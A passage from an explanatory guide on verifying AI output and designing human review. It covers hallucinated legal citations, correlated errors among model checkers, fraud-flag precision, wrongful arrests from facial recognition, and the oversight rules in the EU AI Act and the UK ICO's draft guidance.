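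Checking the claims in a draft cannot reveal what the draft leaves out. If the letter doesn't mention that the cleaner can get free help with her appeal, every claim in it may still pass the check. The agency needs a separate list of what each type of letter must contain.

### Why length matters

If each of a letter's 20 claims is 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the letter has a 67% chance of being error-free (0.98²⁰). A checker that catches 80% of wrong claims leaves 0.4% of claims wrong instead of 2%, and raises the share of error-free letters to 92% (0.996²⁰). To reach 99%, the agency would need no more than about one wrong claim in 2,000 after the check.

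Das and colleagues' results show the same effect. With word search, GPT-5 had similar rates of unsupported claims for data protection law (1.5%) and the civil code (1.2%). But its answers averaged 18 claims on data protection and 7.5 on the civil code, and 20% of the data protection answers had at least one unsupported claim, compared with 8% of the civil code answers. The formula predicts slightly higher shares, 24% and 9%, probably because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

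Shorter letters therefore contain fewer errors. Cutting the letter from 20 claims to 10 would raise the chance that it has no errors from 67% to 82% before any check. Staff can also write fixed paragraphs on deadlines and appeal rights, so the model generates only the parts that differ from case to case.

The checker also makes mistakes. The 1,000 letters contain 20,000 claims, 400 of them wrong. If the checker flags 320 of the wrong claims and 5% of the 19,600 correct ones, it raises 980 false alarms, and about three in four of its flags are mistaken. This happens because wrong claims are only 2% of the total, and fraud screening has the same problem because fraud is rare.

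Checks for invented references can wrongly flag real ones. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the share of fabricated references in surveys of language model research at 17%. A second audit, which used the reference lists in the papers' source files, found about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started from 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 as invented after a deliberately cautious manual check. Before accusing someone of inventing a source, an organisation should have a person look for it.

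### Invented, misread and wrong sources

An invented source is the easiest citation error to catch, because anyone can look it up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that software can match a document's citations against more than 18 million entries in CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. A citation may fail to match only because the database is incomplete. In academic work, a successful match can also mislead. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that Google Scholar already lists some publications that do not exist. The checker has to open the source itself, since a listing may only repeat someone else's invented reference.

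A model can also cite a real source for a claim the source does not support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking a commercial legal tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool answered that the state's courts were split and cited a case that did not support this. A database lookup would not have caught the error, because the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a source must have authority for the question at hand. A ruling may support a sentence word for word and still be useless because it comes from another jurisdiction.

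The third error, a faithful summary of a wrong source, passes both checks. For example, a letter may accurately repeat the old leaflet's deadline, or a brief may rely on a ruling that a higher court has since overturned. Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. The agency can do something similar by recording who issued each document in its store, when it took effect and what has replaced it.

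### How accurate legal research tools are

Companies sell lawyers research tools that combine retrieval with a language model, and some have advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report the first preregistered test of such tools, meaning that the researchers fixed their method in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did so less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but were far from hallucination-free. The tools have changed since the test, so these figures describe an earlier generation.

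Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer functions that compare laws across American states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, for which always answering "yes" would score 50%. Westlaw's tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 provisions that were not in the reference answers, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that were. Westlaw's tool also limits questions to 300 characters, so it received less context than the others.

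STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. The reference answers came from government attorneys, who spend more than six months a year compiling them. Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors and found that many were provisions the attorneys had missed. Correcting for this raised its score to 92%. They corrected only STARA's score, so the commercial tools' scores may also be somewhat too low.

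Other tests have produced better results, but they leave out the largest companies. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* describes an October 2025 comparison of three legal tools and ChatGPT by the testing company Vals AI, using 200 American legal research questions. LawNext (2025) reported that both the legal tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third company, vLex, withdrew before publication.

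Newer models do not always cite more accurately. In a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, though both models are now old.

### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

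The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases overall. The database can't be used to measure how common the problem is, because it omits fabrications that nobody noticed and because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

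Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for them in October, compared with 587 that involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. In the lawyers' cases that involved money, the median amount was $3,000 and the highest was about $110,000, including legal costs.

By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

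Judges and arbitrators have also relied on false citations. Charlotin's database includes a May 2026 case in Georgia in which both a prosecutor and a judge used invented or misrepresented rulings. The state's Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on legal authorities that did not exist.

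Courts are also changing their rules. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California requires its courts to have policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and that the state's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar rule for filings in another state.

Some lawyers caught with fabricated citations or quotations have removed them but kept the claims they supported. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which opposing counsel pointed out fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer filed a corrected version without the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A federal court in Oregon called a similar correction a cover-up because the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements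 of law that rested on them. An agency that finds an invented source in a letter should remove every claim that depends on it, unless it can find a real source that supports the claim.

Scientific papers show a steeper trend. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

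### Choosing who or what checks

The agency can give the check to the model that wrote the letter, another model, a database search or a person.

| Checker | Suited to finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Errors that change from one run to the next | Errors it makes every time |
| Another model | Claims that the passage does not support | Errors that both models make |
| A database search | Invented sources, wrong dates and amounts | Misread sources, errors in the database |
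| A person reading the source | Misread sources, missing context | Errors that take more time than the person has |

Checking text with a second run of the same model is inexpensive, but models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. A different model may also miss errors, because recent tests show that models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

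Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a claim against a passage. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, their votes carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

On the main data set the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6, while panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so results may be better on ordinary letters.

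Choosing a second model from another developer helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of 15 downloadable models judge the same claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted about 13% of the false claims. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. The second model's accuracy therefore matters more than its family.

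Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find errors that two models share without knowing the correct answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written verdicts, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. It cannot reveal an error when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

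Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote could not show which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one model was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions, but that every model was wrong on 5.2% of the mathematics questions. The agency can use a second model to pick out claims for a person to read, but it should not treat claims on which both models agree as verified.

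The agency could sensibly start with a search that compares every date, amount and reference with the rules and the claimant's file. A second model could then check whether the passages support the remaining claims. Staff would read everything that either check flags and a random sample of what passes.

Staff can test the checks by inserting known errors into drafts and counting how many the software finds. If it finds 80 out of 100, its true catch rate for such errors is probably between 71% and 87%. The inserted errors should come from mistakes in real letters, since an absurd date or amount is much easier to detect than a deadline that was correct last year.

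## Requiring further evidence before acting

An AI system's output can be enough to start an inquiry but not to punish someone. For example, a fraud flag justifies asking a claimant for payslips, but the benefits agency needs independent evidence before it suspends the benefit. The more an action would hurt an honest person, the stronger that evidence must be.

### What a second check adds

The system flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. Suppose a case handler obtains payslips for each flagged claim and, after checking them, confirms the flag on 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. If he instead rereads the tax record that the system has already scored, he still confirms the flag on 90% of the fraudulent claims, but also on 60% of the honest ones, because he is relying on the same record that misled the system.

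| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Confirmed with payslips | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Confirmed by rereading the tax record | 81 | 297 | 21% |

Rereading the record achieves very little, yet the file will now state that a person confirmed the flag.

The value of a check depends on how much more often it confirms right flags than wrong ones:

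odds after the check = odds before × (share of right flags confirmed ÷ share of wrong flags confirmed)

Before any check, 90 flags are right and 495 are wrong, so the odds that a flag is right are 90 ÷ 495, or about 0.18. The payslips multiply these odds by 18, and the tax record multiplies them by 1.5. A handler who approved every flag would leave them unchanged.

The agency has to measure how often the check confirms a wrong flag by testing it on honest claims that the system flagged, because testing it on honest claims in general will give too low a figure. A check that wrongly confirms 5% of randomly chosen honest claims as fraud may confirm far more of the flagged ones, since the system flagged them for looking like fraud.

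Evidence can also be independent in most cases but repeat the original error in the rest. Suppose the handler checks another government database that copies some of its wage figures from the tax office. If faulty tax records caused 60 of the 495 false positives, the database will confirm all 60, along with about 22 of the other 435. Precision is then about 50% instead of 77%, although the shared error affects only one false positive in eight.

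A handler can test for this by asking whether the evidence would look different if the flag were wrong. The cleaner's tax record would look the same whether or not she had really earned twice as much in March, but her payslips would differ.

### Matching the evidence to the action

The agency can estimate how sure it must be before it acts. Let *H* be the harm of acting against an honest claimant and *L* the loss from leaving a fraudulent one alone. Acting is better on average when the probability of fraud is above:

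*H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

In the table, the harm from a missed fraud is set at 1,000, as in the earlier examples. The harm figures are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own.

| Action | Harm to an honest claimant | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for payslips | 20 | 2% |
| Suspend payments | 1,000 | 50% |
| Demand repayment of past benefit | 9,000 | 90% |
| Refer the claimant for prosecution | 99,000 | 99% |

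A flag alone justifies only the request for payslips. When the payslips confirm a flag, it is right 77% of the time, which is enough to suspend payments. If bank statements provided a second independent check of the same quality, 98% of the flags confirmed by both would be right. That is enough to demand repayment but not to prosecute. Requiring both checks to confirm a flag would also clear 17 of the 90 fraudulent claimants.

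Under the formula, savings elsewhere can outweigh harm to an honest person. Many people would reject this for the more severe actions, so an agency can reasonably set higher limits than the formula gives.

American courts may already vary how much evidence they require depending on the action. Police need "probable cause" both to search a home and to arrest someone, and lawyers usually assume that this standard requires the same amount of evidence each time. In *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, Abelson (2025) argues that the US Supreme Court also implicitly considers how far the action intrudes on privacy or liberty.

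Checks cost money and delay action against real fraud. At 50 per check, checking all 585 flags costs about 29,000. If each check takes a week and the agency keeps paying each claimant 200 a week, it pays about 16,000 to the 81 claimants whose fraud it then confirms. It also loses 9,000 on the 9 fraudulent claimants it wrongly clears. The total is about 54,000. In return, 470 honest people keep their benefit, which prevents 470,000 of harm if each wrongful suspension does 1,000.

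The second check is less clearly worthwhile. Checking the remaining 106 flags costs about 28,000, calculated the same way, and spares about 24 honest people a wrongful suspension. It is worth doing only if each wrongful suspension causes more than about 1,200 in harm, as it probably would for a tenant at risk of eviction.

### Why a face search always finds someone

Police use facial recognition to identify an unknown person from a picture. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with those for every photograph in a database, and ranks the photographs by similarity. Some photograph must rank first, even if the database has no photograph of that person. The police can set a minimum similarity score so that a search may return nobody, but a high minimum also excludes some true matches, especially when the picture is blurred.

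A larger database contains more strangers who look like the culprit. Suppose that when the software compares photographs of two different people, it gives a similarity score of 93% or more once in 100,000 comparisons. In a database of 10 million photographs, about 100 strangers would reach that score. Even if the culprit is also in the database and reaches it, the score alone gives each of these people only about a 1% chance of being the culprit. A "93% match" describes how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person.

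Showing the match to a witness adds less evidence than it seems to. The software chose this person out of millions because he looks like the culprit, so an honest witness may well see the resemblance too. Suppose a match has a 30% chance of being right, and witnesses pick out 80% of true culprits but also 50% of innocent lookalikes. An identification then raises the chance to only 41%. Location data would be much stronger evidence. If 90% of culprits' phones were near the crime when it happened, but only 1% of innocent lookalikes' phones were, finding the phone there would raise the chance from 30% to 97%.

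Detroit police relied on a weak witness of this kind when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that software had flagged his driving licence photo as a likely match for a man who stole watches from a shop in 2018. A security contractor then picked Williams out of a set of six photographs. She had not seen the theft, only the shop's footage, which was also the source of the picture the police had used in their search.

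### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake identity card took tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on the card through facial recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July.

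Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later acknowledged errors. Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the bank surveillance pictures of the woman. The mistake matters because a thief can put someone else's face on a fake card, so even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card.

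Lipps is suing the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint alleges that she differs from the woman in the footage in build, facial features and tattoos, and that Heck did not investigate thoroughly before requesting the warrant. TechSpot reports further allegations that West Fargo police considered the match too weak to support charges, and that Heck did not disclose that the match came from the fake card. No court has ruled on any of these claims, and the city has declined to comment.

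News reports give her time in jail as six months, nearly six months or 108 days. She left jail around 24 December, so the total was about 163 days, or a little over five months. The 108 days cover only her time in Tennessee. She spent the other 55 or so in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. The face match does not account for all of this time, because part of the detention in Tennessee also concerned alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter.

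Prosecutors dropped the charges once her lawyer had shown them bank records that placed her in Tennessee when the thefts took place. The arrest came about two months after the thefts, so spending a week seeking such records first would have delayed the case very little.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The state attorney's office dropped the case within weeks. Dillon and the American Civil Liberties Union sued several police agencies in June 2026. They argue that the police let an "error-prone" AI system replace an investigation, as CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports. They also allege that the police searched with poor-quality surveillance images and that the software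 rated Dillon a "93% match".

One of the defendants, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, oversees the software's use across Florida. In its reply to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026), it denied failing to train officers. It said that search results are "never 'matches'", that officers must establish probable cause by independent means, and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely on the search alone. The office is thus shifting the blame to another defendant, and no court has yet decided who is responsible.

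CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another, in which sheriff's officers in Jacksonville arrested an innocent man, costing him $45,000. The true number may be higher, because police do not always disclose that they used AI. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that a police report may mention only a review of footage and "subsequent investigation". The defence then sees the evidence police found later, but cannot challenge the software's part in the identification.

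### Rules for using face matches

When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, it agreed to rules on how its police use face searches. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or solely because a witness picked the person out of a photo line-up that followed one. Before holding such a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of face searches and to review past cases where police used them to obtain arrest warrants. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The settlement applies only to Detroit, and it is not a ruling that Williams's arrest was unlawful.

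In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, went further. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued, and Meredith refused to dismiss the case or, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, a doctrine that often shields American officials from such lawsuits.

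At this stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the judge has not found that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Other courts may follow the decision but do not have to.

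Written rules do not ensure that officers look for other evidence. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already treated face matches only as leads, and the Pinellas sheriff's office says the same of its training. A police force can make the rule harder to ignore by adding three questions to its warrant application: how the police first identified the suspect, which picture they searched with, and what evidence they have that does not depend on the search. A judge could then refuse any application that leaves the last answer blank. In Fargo, the second question might have exposed the confusion over the fake card.

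A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes a special warrant for facial recognition and discusses state laws that require probable cause or limit searches to serious or violent crimes. Limiting searches to these crimes should reduce the number of wrong matches, but a wrongful arrest for a violent crime can do more harm than one for theft.

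A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet lets police use only facial recognition algorithms that the US standards agency NIST has evaluated. It requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, though each force must set the figure itself. Police must also keep records of their searches in line with the rules on evidence that could help the defence, which lets a defendant find out that the case began with a face search. The accuracy standard is less useful here, because even a perfect algorithm returns the wrong person if police search with the wrong picture.

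### The school gun alert

Sometimes waiting for more evidence is dangerous. If a student may have a gun, doing nothing could be so harmful that even a small probability justifies some response. But almost all gun alerts will be false, because guns in schools are rare. Suppose a district has 150 schools, each with one false alert a month, and one real gun appears in a year. Then only about one alert in 1,800 is correct. Sending armed officers to every alert would put many students in danger, whereas having someone look at the picture takes seconds and harms nobody.

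Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, had such a check. In October 2025, an AI system that scans camera footage for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had been holding a crisp packet. The district's safety staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who did not realise the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

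Omnilert, which supplies the system, said the process had worked as intended because people had quickly verified the alert. The review did work as intended, but it is useful only if it can stop the response. The police response went ahead because one person had not learned of the cancellation. A safer procedure would require positive confirmation from the safety staff before anyone calls the police about an alert. A lost message would then delay the response, which could be deadly if the gun were real, so the district would need to staff the review at all times and set a time limit of perhaps 30 seconds. The district should also send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert.

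### AI and second readings of mammograms

Medicine often tolerates false alarms because a harmless check follows. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) points out that systems that detect infections often accept more false positives to avoid missing contagious people, and medical staff then examine the cases. A large Swedish trial similarly used AI to decide which mammograms (breast X-rays) needed a second reading.

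In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but it was never used alone to decide whether a woman had cancer.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readings.

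| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening in the Swedish programme caught more cancers without causing more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed that it reduced the number of readings by 44%. It did this by moving second readings from the many low-risk images to the few high-risk ones. The agency's checks in the example above, by contrast, improve precision but cause it to miss some fraud.

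The fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual method on this measure, and it did. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women, and finding out how many would take longer follow-up. The trial also tested only one product in one country's screening programme.

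The radiologists could see the risk scores and the marked areas, so their readings were not independent of the software. A mark may lead a radiologist to suspect cancer she would not otherwise have suspected, or to pay less attention to unmarked areas. The independent evidence comes afterwards, when a woman with a suspicious mammogram returns for more images and, if necessary, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue for examination under a microscope. A false alarm therefore usually leads to an anxious wait and further tests, not cancer treatment.

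## Setting up human review

A benefits agency that wants to see payslips before it suspends a payment needs a case handler to request them, read them and drop the flag if it is wrong. How much the case handler can achieve depends largely on decisions that managers make before human review begins.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

A 20-minute check of all 10,000 claims would take 3,333 hours. Because a wrong flag can leave a tenant without rent money, the agency can limit the review to the 585 flagged claims and pay the others without it. Staff should still investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how much fraud the system misses.

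The handler has to see the flag before the payment stops, so the payment software should ignore a flag until the handler has entered a decision. The agency also has to decide what happens to a flag that nobody has reviewed by payday. If payment stops by default, payments will be suspended without review whenever the agency is short of staff.

A score on its own gives the handler nothing to check. He needs to know which entries raised it, such as the cleaner's doubled income in March, and how old they are. He also needs independent evidence and should know that about 85% of flags are wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that overseers do worse when relevant information is hidden, late or scattered across several systems. If the payslips are in an archive that takes ten minutes to search, a busy handler will often decide without them.

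### Time for each case

Reviewing 585 flags takes 195 hours at 20 minutes each, or 19.5 hours at two minutes each, but two minutes is barely enough to read the score and click "confirm". The number of flags depends on the threshold, so the agency should choose its threshold and staffing together.

| Threshold | Flags | Hours at 20 minutes each | Hours at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,582 | 527 | 53 |
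| 60 | 585 | 195 | 19.5 |
| 75 | 273 | 91 | 9 |
| 90 | 159 | 53 | 5 |

Suppose the agency keeps the threshold at 60 but gives the handler only 60 hours. He can check 135 flags properly, which leaves two minutes for each of the other 450. If he confirms all 450, and checking payslips clears 95% of the honest people among the 135, about 386 honest claimants lose their benefit. If he had time to check every flag properly, 25 would lose it.

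At a threshold of 90, the same 60 hours would be enough to check every flag. If the payslip check worked equally well on these claims, the agency would wrongly suspend about 5 people and catch 54 frauds instead of 88. Keeping the lower threshold without adding staff would therefore lead the agency to wrongly suspend about 11 more people for each extra fraud it caught.

### The power to change the outcome

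Handlers must be able to drop a flag without a supervisor's approval, or they are only making recommendations. They should also be able to ask for more evidence while payments continue, and to report suspected faults to someone who can switch the system off.

Small obstacles can weaken this power. On the earlier figures, a handler who checks payslips for all 585 flags should drop about 479 of them. If dropping a flag requires a ten-minute form and confirming one requires no form, he has about 80 hours of extra work. The agency should ask for the same short explanation for either decision.

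### Approval, monitoring and review of performance

Having a person approve each case suits decisions that can seriously harm an individual and can wait for a check, such as suspending a benefit or rejecting a job applicant. It becomes expensive when there are many cases.

Monitoring means that a person watches the system run and steps in when something goes wrong. It suits work that moves too fast for case-by-case approval. In air traffic control, an example from Gaube and colleagues, software predicts flight paths and suggests ways to avoid collisions. Controllers can ignore a suggestion or disable a faulty tool, while supervisors watch the workload across sectors. However, people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive watching. Aircraft also keep flying when the software is stopped, so controllers need a safe way to work without it. The agency could use monitoring for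 a language model that answers routine questions, but not for benefit suspensions, because someone watching a screen would not notice the harm they cause.

Reviewing the system's overall performance reveals errors that no single case can show. An analyst with a year of results can tell that the system wrongly flags 20% of honest couriers, while a handler reading one courier's file cannot. By the time the analyst finds this, however, many couriers have already had to explain themselves. The agency therefore needs both this review and approval of each suspension.

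### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, through approval and live monitoring. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks and can lead to changes in the model or in how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The agency might divide oversight as follows.

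| Layer | Overseer | Looks for | Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Case handler | Flags that the payslips contradict | Drop the flag |
| Systemic | Analyst | Unequal error rates, a rise in dropped flags | Change the threshold, stop the scoring, ask the provider to retrain the model |
| Compliance | Legal officer | Suspensions that nobody reviewed | Halt suspensions until managers fix the procedure |

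The layers have to exchange information. If the handler drops three flags in a week on couriers with many small payments, he should tell the analyst, who can check whether the system has a general problem with couriers. The analyst should also warn the handlers, who will otherwise keep treating each case as an exception.

Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for recording each overseer's tasks, powers and sources of information. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring system scores recorded interviews, and its transcripts are worst when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager gets a warning about bad transcripts and can disregard the score, while a technician compares scores between groups. Filling in the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem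 to the other. The framework's own designers did these exercises on paper, so whether the framework reduces errors remains untested.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

From December 2027, the EU will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems in listed uses such as benefit screening. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

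The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the figure stays at 20%. Police and border authorities are exempt where the two-person rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so many of the searches that could lead to a wrongful arrest may not be covered.

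*Article 26*, also in the Commission's text, separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides these responsibilities. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and tiredness. They see a considerable risk that providers will merely add a warning to the instructions, which would not help a handler who has two minutes per file. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely, although these can go too far and lead people to reject correct outputs.

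### The UK criteria for meaningful human involvement

Under British law, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and the organisation then has to provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out five criteria for the person involved.

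| Criterion | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Timing | The handler reviews the flag before the payment stops |
| Influence | The payment software follows his decision, not the flag |
| Authority | He can drop a flag without asking permission |
| Training | He understands how the system scores claims and where it tends to fail |
| Relevant data | He considers the payslips and the entries behind the score |

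The ICO applies its criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks do not meet them. If the agency checks 59 of its 585 flags, the other 526 people still receive a decision that nobody reviewed. A random spot check is still useful for systemic oversight because it can show that most flags are wrong. Helping to design the system does not count as human involvement either, nor does a review that happens only if the person complains.

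Under the draft, approving a benefit also counts as a significant decision, so the agency would probably need the safeguards for claims it pays automatically, even though few of those claimants will object.

Organisations often overestimate how meaningful their human reviews are. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed their managers were meaningfully involved in decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrates on candidates rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button. A government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84% of organisations using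 AI say they check its outputs, but some of those checks may be just as cursory.

The guidance was not yet final in mid-November 2026. The ICO's consultation ended on 29 May, and its *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". The criteria may therefore change, but the law already requires meaningful involvement.

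EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions more tightly than British law now does. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their Uber income while blocked. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

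### Records to keep

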